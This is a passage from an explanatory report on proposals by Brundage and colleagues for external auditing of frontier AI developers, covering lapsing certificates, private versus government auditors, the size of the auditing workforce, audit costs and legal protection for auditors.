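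Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course in which an auditor's certificate would lapse automatically when the company changed its model or safeguards in an important way. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. The company could still release the model, but a hospital or government department that bought only audited systems would have to stop using it, and an insurer might charge more. This would put pressure on companies that depend on such customers, but very little on a company that used its most dangerous model only internally.

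### Governments or private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing and governments to oversee them. Their model is the US body created after the collapse of Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that a state that both regulated and audited AI would have too much power over it.

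The paper's appendix weakens the argument for private reviewers based on their expertise. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. A government can also force a company to open its records, as the European Commission now can. But government testers publish little about individual models, and a minister who wants a national company to succeed may not welcome a critical report. Publication and freedom from political pressure are therefore stronger reasons than skill for keeping private reviewers.

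### Whether enough people can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in January 2026. They thought the field could probably cover every frontier developer at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest.

Finding skilled people seems to be a bigger obstacle than finding money. AAL-2 audits of all six companies in the White House accord would cost roughly $6 million, at an estimated price of about $1 million each. That is less than a tenth of what METR raised in the first half of 2026.

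Brundage and colleagues suggest increasing the supply of auditors by accrediting them and training academics to work with them. Homewood and colleagues propose that accounting firms take over routine checks of procedure so that specialists can spend their time on models and safety arguments. An auditor with a small budget might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if a developer could sue over a critical report, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They also warn that carelessly drafted protections could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when an audited model causes harm.
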